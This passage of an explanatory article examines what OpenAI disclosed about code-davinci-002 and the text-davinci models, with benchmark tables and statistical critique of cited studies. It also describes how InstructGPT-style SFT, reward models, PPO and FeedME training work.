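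Microsoft's *Codex models and Azure OpenAI Service* describes the training data the same way and uses code-davinci-002 as its example of a Codex model. OpenAI's model index, as preserved on the bookmarking site scuttle.klotz.me, adds that code-davinci-002 is a base model and therefore "good for pure code-completion tasks". The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about the two models.

| | Largest Codex model in the 2021 paper | code-davinci-002 |
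|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 billion | Not disclosed |
| Code in the training data | 159 GB of Python | Billions of lines in several languages |
| Natural language in the training data | From GPT-3's pretraining | Included, amount not disclosed |
| Tokens of training | 100 billion after GPT-3's pretraining | Not disclosed |
| Data cutoff | May 2020 for the code | June 2021 |
| Starting weights | GPT-3 model of the same size | Not disclosed |

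OpenAI called Codex a "descendant" of GPT-3 and, on a 2022 page about Codex applications, a system "based on" it. Either phrase could mean that OpenAI continued training davinci's weights or that it trained a new network with a similar design. Good scores on code don't show which it did, because Chen and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch could do just as well. The name code-davinci-002 suggests a model with 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI never confirmed that figure.

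Many papers filled these gaps with the 2021 paper, or with guesses:

| Paper | Model it discusses | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) | Codex in the API, before code-davinci-002 | Trained on the 179 GB of Python from the 2021 paper |
| *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) | "davinci-001" version of Codex | Details not public, but probably similar to the 12-billion-parameter model |
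| *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) | "davinci-codex" | Exact size unknown, but earlier work suggests 175 billion parameters |
| *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) | code-davinci-002 | 175 billion parameters, with the 2021 paper as the reference for Codex |
| *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) | The Codex models in general | The 2021 paper describes their training in detail |

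The second and third papers present the model's size as a guess, and their guesses differ by a factor of almost 15. The fourth states the size as a fact and cites the 2021 Codex paper, though the largest model in that paper had 12 billion parameters. A reader who follows the citation to learn about code-davinci-002 will find the wrong size, the wrong training data and a data cutoff more than a year too early.

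The 2021 paper is the right source for HumanEval and the models it tested, but OpenAI's model index is the better source for code-davinci-002. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) cites the index and correctly reports that text-davinci-002 was based on code-davinci-002.

### Why researchers used a code model for English

Code-davinci-002 became popular for tasks unrelated to programming. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that people were using it for "all sorts of other purposes", partly because it was free. OpenAI did not charge for Codex during its beta period, which lasted more than a year. The main restriction was a rate limit, which *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* reports as 20 requests a minute. The free access ended when OpenAI withdrew Codex from its API in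 March 2023.

Another reason was the context length, which was almost four times that of davinci. This was useful for few-shot tests, especially when each example contained a long passage or a worked solution.

Code-davinci-002 was sold for writing code, but it could also do very well on few-shot tests in ordinary English. Ye and colleagues gave the models three solved examples and asked them to identify opinions in laptop reviews. Code-davinci-002 got 97 percent right, compared with about 85 percent for text-davinci-002 and 86 percent for text-davinci-003. The comparison is a little rough because they tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples.

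*Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback* (2023) used code-davinci-002 alongside text-davinci-003 for question answering and dialogue. It credits the code model with "unparalleled proficiency" in producing human-like language. Many results that seem to describe a programming model therefore describe the base model of the GPT-3.5 series.

### Writing common sense as Python

Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) made more direct use of the model's training on code in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*. They studied tasks whose answer is a graph, a set of items with links between them. For example, a plan for watering plants is a set of steps, with links showing which steps come before others. They suspected that it would be easier for a language model to write a graph as a Python program than as a long list of links, because programs often contain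 this kind of structure.

Here is a made-up example in their format:

```python
class Tree:
    goal = "water the plants"

    def __init__(self):
        # nodes
        fill_the_can = Node()
        carry_it_outside = Node()
        pour_the_water = Node()

        # edges
        fill_the_can.children = [carry_it_outside]
        carry_it_outside.children = [pour_the_water]
```

The prompt contained several complete examples like this, followed by a new one with only the goal filled in. The model completed the program, and the researchers converted it back into a graph. Code-davinci-002 produced valid Python almost every time.

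They compared it with two models they called "Davinci" and "Curie". These were the instruction-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-curie-001, not the base models davinci and curie. The table shows some of the main results.

| Task | code-davinci-002, Python prompt | text-davinci-002, text prompt | text-curie-001, text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link the steps of a plan (F1) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 10.6 |
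| Track where things are during a process (F1) | 63.0 | 58.0 | 36.1 |
| Draw a well-formed graph of an argument (%) | 45.2 | 23.6 | 5.0 |
| Write a whole plan with the same shape as the reference (%) | 53 | 64 | 15 |

Code-davinci-002 did best on the first three tasks. On the argument graphs, with 30 examples in its prompt, it also beat T5, an older Google language model that had been fine-tuned on 1,500 examples. For whole plans, its wording was closer to the reference plans, but text-davinci-002 more often got the shape right. Three of the researchers compared 20 pairs of plans without knowing which model had written them, and half the time they had no preference on correctness.

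Madaan and colleagues concluded that models of code are better at this kind of reasoning than models of natural language. But text-davinci-002, which they treated as a model of natural language, was an instruction-tuned descendant of code-davinci-002, the base model they compared it with. They had little chance of knowing this before OpenAI's model index appeared. Both models had been trained on code, so the comparison can't show what code training added.

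They also tested both models with both kinds of prompt, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model:

| Model and prompt | Well-formed argument graphs (%) | Argument graphs with the right stance (%) | Correct links among those proposed for a plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, text | 33.2 | 7.1 | 43.1 |
| text-davinci-002, Python | 33.0 | 15.4 | 50.6 |
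| code-davinci-002, text | 38.0 | 18.2 | 45.3 |
| code-davinci-002, Python | 45.2 | 23.7 | 57.3 |

The Python prompt helped both models on most measures, and code-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-002 with either prompt. Madaan and colleagues write that combining the code model with the Python prompt improved results by more than the two separate gains added together. This is true in the first and last columns but not in the middle one, where the separate gains add up to 19.3 points and the combined gain is 16.6.

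The baseline scores differ between the two tests. With a text prompt, text-davinci-002 drew 23.6 percent of argument graphs correctly in the first test and 33.2 percent in the second, which reduces code-davinci-002's lead from about 22 points to 12. For the plans, the main results list a precision of 50.6 percent for text-davinci-002 with a text prompt, but the second test lists the same score for a Python prompt. One of the two labels may be wrong.

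It's also unclear how much the prompt had to look like code. Of the three Python formats tested for the argument graphs, the best, which scored 45.2, just put a text list of the links inside quotation marks in a Python class. The format that built the graph out of Python objects scored 39.2, barely better than the 38.0 for plain text. Small changes in layout may explain as much of the result as the model's knowledge of programming.

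Instruction tuning could explain some of the remaining gap between the models. In more recent open models, it can raise one score and lower another even when the code training is the same. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models. In the 14-billion-parameter version, instruction tuning raised the score from 51.8 to 57.5 on a code-completion test but lowered it from 73.3 to 54.9 on a test of filling in missing code in the middle of a program. Whether code training improved step-by-step reasoning is a separate question, which requires comparing models with and without code training.

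Madaan and colleagues had no official figures for the models' sizes, so they measured the average loss per token on code and on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Loss on code | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 0.46 | 2.71 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.63 | 2.25 |
| text-curie-001 | 1.17 | 3.32 |

They took this as evidence that the first two models had similar capacity. But the Wikipedia column corresponds to a perplexity of about 15 for code-davinci-002 and 9.5 for text-davinci-002, and there is no obvious reason why instruction tuning should make a model so much better at predicting Wikipedia text. Either the measurement had a problem, or OpenAI's short description of how it made text-davinci-002 is incomplete.

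Madaan and colleagues also compared code-davinci-002 with code-davinci-001. With the same prompts and the format shown above, the newer model scored 56.5 on linking the steps of a plan, and the older one scored 29.7. They describe the older model as smaller and conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the format of the prompt. But OpenAI did not disclose the size of either model, and newer or better training data could have produced the same difference.

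## How were the text-davinci models taught to follow instructions?

OpenAI made the text-davinci models by training base models further on answers that people had written or judged. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of training for InstructGPT, a set of models made from GPT-3 base models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for models in its API, but it made text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a different method. The paper is still the fullest account of this kind of training, because OpenAI described how it trained the API models in only a line or two each.

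### Learning from written answers

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers. OpenAI needed prompts that read like requests, but customers rarely sent them to the original GPT-3 models. So about 40 contractors, here called raters, wrote many of the prompts and an answer to each.

OpenAI trained an early model on some of these answers, put it in the API and collected the prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models. The early model dates from January 2021 and was probably davinci-instruct-beta. If so, OpenAI made davinci-instruct-beta with SFT alone.

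The later models learned from three sets of prompts:

| Training stage | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers | Total | What the raters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The tasks are less varied than the first row suggests, because OpenAI often made several prompts from one instruction by changing the solved examples. Still, SFT doesn't need much data. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* puts the minimum at 1,000 to 10,000 good examples for a particular field.

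The customers' requests differed a lot from the tasks in academic benchmarks. About 46 percent asked the model to write something, such as a story, and 11 percent asked for ideas. Only 6 percent asked it to classify a text or answer a question about one, which is what many benchmarks test. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but usually counts only the tokens of the answer, not the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the same answers 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting answers it hadn't trained on, but raters liked its answers better with more passes. The loss on unseen answers was therefore a poor guide to how useful the model would be.

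### Turning rankings into a reward

It is easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so in the second step the raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

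The reward model learns by minimising this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking, $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l is the other answer, and $r_\theta$ is the reward. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in reward between $y_w$ and $y_l$ into the probability that a rater would prefer $y_w$.

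If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected answers.

Only differences in reward affect this loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI shifted the scale so that the answers raters wrote themselves had an average reward of 0. An answer with a reward of 2 should beat an answer with a reward of 0 in about 88 percent of comparisons.

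At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Pairs from the same ranking share answers, so the model was processing each answer many times. The researchers solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three sizes of InstructGPT, partly because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable.

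### Training against the reward

In the third step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model learns from rewards for its own answers. It receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer, which the reward model scores. Another network estimates what reward to expect. OpenAI used the PPO algorithm, which makes the tokens of an answer more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. PPO also keeps each update small, because once a token's probability has moved by about 20 percent in the favoured direction, moving it further in that update brings no benefit.

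A reward model is only an approximation of what people like. If the language model moves too far from the kind of text that the raters compared, it can find answers that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the new model and the SFT model assign to the answer, and $\beta$, set to 0.02, controls the strength of the penalty. For an answer with a reward of 2.0 and a log ratio of 10, the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the net reward is 1.8.

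A log ratio of 10, which gives a penalty of 0.2, means that the new model is about 22,000 times as likely as the SFT model to write that exact answer. In an answer of 50 tokens, this requires each token to become only about 22 percent more probable on average. When the researchers varied $\beta$, human ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with no penalty or with one 100 times stronger.

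They also trained a variant called PPO-ptx, which keeps practising on GPT-3's original training text while it learns from rewards. Its full objective is

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

The second term rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well. Its weight, $\gamma$, was 27.8 in the PPO-ptx models and 0 in the plain PPO models. For every answer it wrote during training, a PPO-ptx model processed eight pieces of pretraining text, which doubled the training time. Results the paper reports for "InstructGPT" without further detail are for PPO-ptx.

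PPO started from a different SFT model than the one the paper tests. The researchers trained this starting model with two passes over the written answers instead of 16, and mixed in 10 percent pretraining text. The difference between the paper's SFT and PPO scores therefore includes more than the effect of reinforcement learning.

### What the raters preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons (±3 points). This fell to 71 percent (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt began with examples meant to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening, and the winner was selected by reward model score.

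In the best-known result, raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The paper's main chart compares the two models indirectly, by showing how often raters preferred each one to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

This result is about carrying out customers' requests, and a preference for the small model there doesn't mean that it knew more. On most benchmarks, it was still far behind the large GPT-3. It scored 55.2 on HellaSwag without examples in the prompt, compared with 78.1 for the large model. On DROP, which asks questions that require some reasoning about a passage, it scored 14.7, compared with 27.5.

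The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

InstructGPT also invented less. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, depended much more on the prompt:

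| Prompt | GPT-3, truthful and informative (%) | InstructGPT, truthful and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six solved examples | 25.1 | 68.9 |
| Instruction to answer only if certain | 22.6 | 49.4 |
| Both | 24.2 | 31.5 |

When the instruction was added to the examples, InstructGPT's score fell by more than half. The instruction told the model to reply "I have no comment" when it wasn't certain, and that reply counts as truthful but not informative. In the preprint, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the conference version they write only "more often".

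Training InstructGPT to follow instructions also made it follow harmful ones. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Without either instruction, the two models' output was about equally toxic.

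The training also led InstructGPT to hedge, which could matter in tests of confidence. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer but there were "many theories", and then gave some. Raters were instructed to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged the hedging.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78 percent of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79 percent. Instruction tuning can therefore produce quite different models from the same base, depending on whose instructions are in the training data.

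### Who the raters were

OpenAI hired the raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants took a screening test that measured how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The raters were not representative of the world's population or of OpenAI's customers.

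Two raters agreed about 73 percent of the time, but OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. The reward model was therefore trained on many judgements that another rater might have disagreed with.

Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned only the tastes of a few individuals. The result is weaker evidence about people in general, since OpenAI recruited both groups through the same two companies.

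The raters also put helpfulness first when producing training data, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. A model that had learned exactly what the raters favored in training could therefore still lose points in those tests.

### The alignment tax

In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI argued that this training mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2 percent of the computation and data of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a model to do what users want could also lower its scores on some other tasks, which they call an alignment tax.

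The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. In each cell, the first number is the score without solved examples and the second is the score with them.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage, F1) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage, F1) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
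| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| QuAC (questions in dialogue, F1) | 42.6 / 45.4 | 45.2 / 48.8 | 34.5 / 36.0 | 41.6 / 47.0 |
| HellaSwag (choice of ending, %) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?, %) | 56.3 / 61.4 | 57.0 / 70.0 | 70.4 / 71.1 | 66.8 / 76.5 |

Without solved examples in the prompt, plain PPO scored 20.6 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD v2, 14.8 lower on translation and 14.5 lower on DROP. Mixing in pretraining text (PPO-ptx) recovered about four fifths of the loss on SQuAD v2 and two thirds of the loss on translation, but only 2 points on DROP. With solved examples, it recovered all of the loss on SQuAD v2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3.

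The researchers also tried a simpler fix, strengthening the penalty for drifting. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times stronger did not restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. Mixing in pretraining text took more computing time but had little effect on what raters preferred.

Part of the alignment tax may come from a change in how the model words its answers. On SQuAD v2, DROP, QuAC and translation, the model writes an answer, which the tester compares with a reference text. A correct answer in a full sentence gets a lower F1 score than the two or three words in the reference. On HellaSwag and RTE, the tester compares the probabilities of fixed options, so wording matters less. Plain PPO lost only 3 to 4 points on HellaSwag and gained about 10 or more on RTE. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive, but a drop in F1 doesn't necessarily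 mean the model lost knowledge.

The DROP scores support the same conclusion. Without examples, SFT alone lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.8. With four solved passages in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9, slightly better than GPT-3 did. Four examples wouldn't have restored a lost ability, so the SFT model must still have been able to answer the questions.

In the paper's full results, the rows for summarising news articles and Reddit posts contain the same scores for every model. The datasets are different, so at least one row is probably a copying error, and anyone reusing the results would do better to leave both out.

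### What OpenAI served instead

OpenAI's announcement said the InstructGPT models in its API were trained with RLHF. But a footnote said the API models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe in a future publication. The paper that followed in March described PPO.

Most readers wrongly thought the paper described the API models. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a late 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, shows how widespread the mistake was. Its author had spent months telling dozens of people that text-davinci-002 behaved oddly "due to RLHF", and no one had objected. The post withdraws that explanation after several sources told the author that OpenAI had not used RLHF for the model.

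OpenAI soon explained in its model index how it had trained these models. It made text-davinci-002 with FeedME and text-davinci-003 with PPO, using reward models trained on human comparisons. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the index entries for both. OpenAI also used FeedME for text-davinci-001 and the smaller models text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001.

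None of the served models is known to be one from the InstructGPT paper. Text-davinci-003 comes closest in method, but it belongs to the GPT-3.5 series, so its base was trained on newer data and a large amount of source code. Text-davinci-001 has the same base as the paper's models but was trained with a different method. The famous result for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT doesn't apply to text-babbage-001, even though the two are probably similar in size.

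A paper that tested text-davinci-002 and cites Ouyang and colleagues for its training therefore describes a different procedure and base model than the ones used. The alignment tax measured for plain PPO is also a poor guide to text-davinci-001. The SFT column is probably closer, since FeedME is also a form of supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison is rough because Ouyang and colleagues' SFT models learned only from answers that people had written.

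### How FeedME works

FeedME stands for "Feedback Made Easy", according to Ye and colleagues. Raters score answers from existing models from 1 to 7 for overall quality. OpenAI then fine-tunes the new model on the answers that scored 7 and on answers written by people, using the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, without a reward model or PPO.

Choosing only the top answers usually makes a model's outputs less varied. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the source model writes answer $y$ and $a(x,y)$ is the chance that a rater gives it a 7, then the answers that survive follow the distribution

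$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y')}$$

Here is a made-up example for the request "Write the first line of a letter of complaint". The last column shows the result if a model learns the filtered distribution perfectly and then supplies the answers for a second round of the same procedure.

| Style of answer | Share of samples (%) | Chance of scoring 7 (%) | Share after filtering (%) | Share after a second round (%) |
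|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 40 | 50 | 71 | 88 |
| Blunt | 30 | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| Humorous | 20 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Sarcastic | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate preference for formal complaints, applied twice, raised their share of the answers from 40 to 88 percent, even though no rater said that complaints should always be formal. Filtering could instead make the outputs more varied if raters disliked the source model's most common answer, and the answers written by people add some variety back.

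Filtering also discards information. Answers that scored 6 or 1 are both absent from the training data, so the model doesn't learn that the first is nearly right and the second is terrible. Nor does training teach it to favour the best of the answers that scored 7.

PPO keeps pushing towards higher rewards. For the penalised reward $R$ given earlier, and without the pretraining term, the ideal solution is

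$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.02, if one answer's reward is only 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times what it was in the SFT model. Real training probably stops well short of this ideal, but the formula shows why PPO can concentrate a model's answers even more strongly than filtering does. So we can't tell from a lack of variety in a model's answers which of the two methods OpenAI used.

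### Whose answers did text-davinci-002 imitate?

The model index does not identify the models that wrote the top-rated answers. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT project, which models they were. He replied that the answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", and that probably very few, if any, came from base models.

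The earlier models could have learned from written answers alone, from a previous round of FeedME or from PPO. If some were PPO models, text-davinci-002 would have acquired behaviour from RLHF by imitating them, even though OpenAI didn't use RLHF to train it directly. The same commenter suggested that fine-tuning might then only have "cloned" behaviour that RLHF had produced. Without the training data, outsiders can't test this on the GPT-3 models themselves.

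Some researchers use "RLHF" only for training against a reward model with an algorithm such as PPO. Others use it for any method that rewards a model's own outputs according to human ratings, which can include FeedME. The statement that text-davinci-002 "is not an RLHF model" is therefore safe under the narrower definition but debatable under the broader one.

### Which variants differ by one step?

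Measuring a training method's effect requires two models that differ only in that method. The text-davinci models nominally include three such pairs.

| Pair | Documented step | What else could differ |
|---|---|---|
| davinci and text-davinci-001 | FeedME | Any training that OpenAI left out of its short description |
| code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 | FeedME | The same, and possibly answers from models with a different base |
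| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | PPO | New prompts and comparisons, further SFT, or added pretraining text |

Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 looks like a fourth option, since OpenAI used FeedME for both, but it changes the base model.

The models within each of the table's three pairs may also differ in their training data. OpenAI's model index warned that models made with the same method might have learned from different data, because OpenAI generally used the best datasets it had at the time. OpenAI did not publish the number of examples, the prompts or the raters' instructions for any of the three later models.

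Leike's reply complicates the relationship between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. Many of the "previously trained models" were probably descendants of davinci, since OpenAI had been fine-tuning those for more than a year. Text-davinci-002 would then have one base model's parameters but would have learned how to answer partly from descendants of another. Madaan and colleagues also found, oddly, that text-davinci-002 predicted Wikipedia text much better than code-davinci-002 did, which is another reason to suspect that the official description is incomplete.

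The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is the only one in the family where PPO is the only change OpenAI named. In the paper, PPO started from an SFT model made for that purpose, and both stages included pretraining text. OpenAI didn't disclose whether it did the same for text-davinci-003, or whether PPO started from the exact weights of text-davinci-002. Differences between the two models could therefore come from other changes in the November 2022 release as well as from PPO.

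## How much do scores differ between variants on the same test?

In 2023, Ye and colleagues gave the same tests to six models: davinci, text-davinci-001, code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Scores on a single test often differed by 20 points or more, and the newest model was often not the best. The ranking also changed with the number of solved examples in the prompt, and a variant could move from near the bottom with none to the top with three.

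### Six models on 21 datasets

The 21 datasets cover nine language-understanding tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another and labelling parts of speech. For each dataset, Ye and colleagues gathered many prompts and kept the three that worked best. They don't say which model they used to pick the prompts, so the choice may have favoured some variants. They tested the models with no examples, one example and three examples. They seem to have tested davinci with only one prompt per dataset.

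Without examples, text-davinci-003 had the highest score on 9 of the 21 datasets, code-davinci-002 on 5, gpt-3.5-turbo on 4 and text-davinci-002 on 3. Only three datasets had scores that rose at every step from davinci through the three text-davinci models to gpt-3.5-turbo.

The table shows ten of the datasets. In each cell, the first number is the score without examples and the second is the score with three. Each score is an average over three prompts, except davinci's. Scores are F1 for SQuAD, ACE and CoNLL, and the percentage of correct answers for the other datasets. "None" means too few of the model's answers could be scored.

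| Dataset | davinci | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval laptops (opinion of a feature) | 79 → 96 | 85 → 83 | 93 → 97 | 86 → 85 | 84 → 86 | 86 → 90 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 52 → 79 | 63 → 78 | 79 → 92 | 68 → 85 | 66 → 89 | 55 → 80 |
| ACE 2005 (find names) | 1 → 33 | 13 → 26 | 25 → 65 | 33 → 36 | 37 → 54 | 35 → 48 |
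| CoNLL 2003 (find names) | 11 → 47 | 19 → 36 | 69 → 55 | 55 → 62 | 50 → 58 | 43 → 58 |
| MNLI, matched (does one sentence follow?) | 30 → 34 | 42 → 49 | 48 → 75 | 53 → 70 | 64 → 72 | 69 → 69 |
| WSJ (parts of speech) | 0 → 47 | None | 47 → 86 | 71 → 79 | 75 → 84 | None → 77 |
| IMDB (is a review positive?) | 78 → 85 | 93 → 91 | 89 → 85 | 92 → 87 | 92 → 86 | 91 → 89 |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 32 → 68 | 22 → 54 | 70 → 84 | 73 → 73 | 70 → 69 | 74 → 70 |
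| QQP (same question?) | 32 → 70 | 36 → 65 | 38 → 79 | 63 → 80 | 81 → 83 | 79 → 81 |
| WSC273 (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 50 → 50 | 52 → 51 | 51 → 57 | 61 → 62 | 62 → 63 | 66 → 58 |

With three examples, code-davinci-002 has the highest score on six of these ten datasets, and it scores 29 points higher than text-davinci-002 on ACE 2005. Without examples, code-davinci-002 leads on only three of the ten, and text-davinci-002 scores about 25 points higher than it on both QQP and WSJ. On WSC273, the instruction-tuned descendants of code-davinci-002 score higher than it does, with or without examples.

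Ye and colleagues also tested how robust the models were to altered test questions. In one test, they added a distracting sentence to the passages in SQuAD 1.1, an earlier version of the reading dataset. With three examples in the prompt, the F1 scores of the five models tested this way fell by 19 to 23 points. Code-davinci-002's score fell the least and gpt-3.5-turbo's the most, so the later models were no more robust to this change.

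### What a test of 100 items can support

Ye and colleagues tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset because OpenAI limited how often they could use the API. They tested text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000 items, and text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo on whole datasets. They write that this doesn't affect the overall trends, but it does affect many individual comparisons.

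Take the laptop reviews. With three examples, code-davinci-002 scored 97.0 percent on 100 items, and text-davinci-002 scored 85.5 percent on 331. A score's standard error measures how much it would typically vary from one random sample of items to the next:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of items. The standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{100}} = 0.017 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.855 \times 0.145}{331}} = 0.019$$

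or 1.7 and 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.6 points. The gap of 11.5 points is more than four times as large, and a 95 percent confidence interval for it runs from roughly 6 to 17 points. An unlucky random draw is therefore a poor explanation.

The calculation assumes that the 100 items are a random sample, but Ye and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. If they took the first 100 in the file, those items may have been easier than the rest. Davinci, a much older model, answered 96 percent of its 100 items correctly, while the four models tested on all 331 items scored between 83 and 90 percent. The two models tested on only 100 items are also the only base models in the study, so their high scores could come from easier items or from the lack of instruction tuning. Running text-davinci-002 on the same 100 items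 would have distinguished between these explanations.

Smaller gaps are much weaker evidence of a difference between models. On MNLI with three examples, code-davinci-002 scored 75.0 percent and text-davinci-003 scored 72.1. The standard error of the first score alone is 4.3 points, so the test doesn't show which model is better. For a score near 50 percent, a sample of 100 items gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The paper's ± figures appear to measure how much a score varied between the three prompts, not this sampling error. One of code-davinci-002's scores on restaurant reviews is 98.00 ± 0.00, but its score could still be different on other reviews.

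The study also seems to treat unscorable answers differently from one model to another. Ye and colleagues counted davinci's as wrong, but they probably left out three of code-davinci-002's in one test on the laptop reviews, where it scored 90.72 percent. That score is impossible with 100 items but matches 88 correct answers out of 97. If davinci's unscorable answers were also left out, its score on the laptop reviews without examples would be 92 percent instead of 79, because it got 79 of its 86 scorable answers right.

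### Exam questions and hard reasoning tasks

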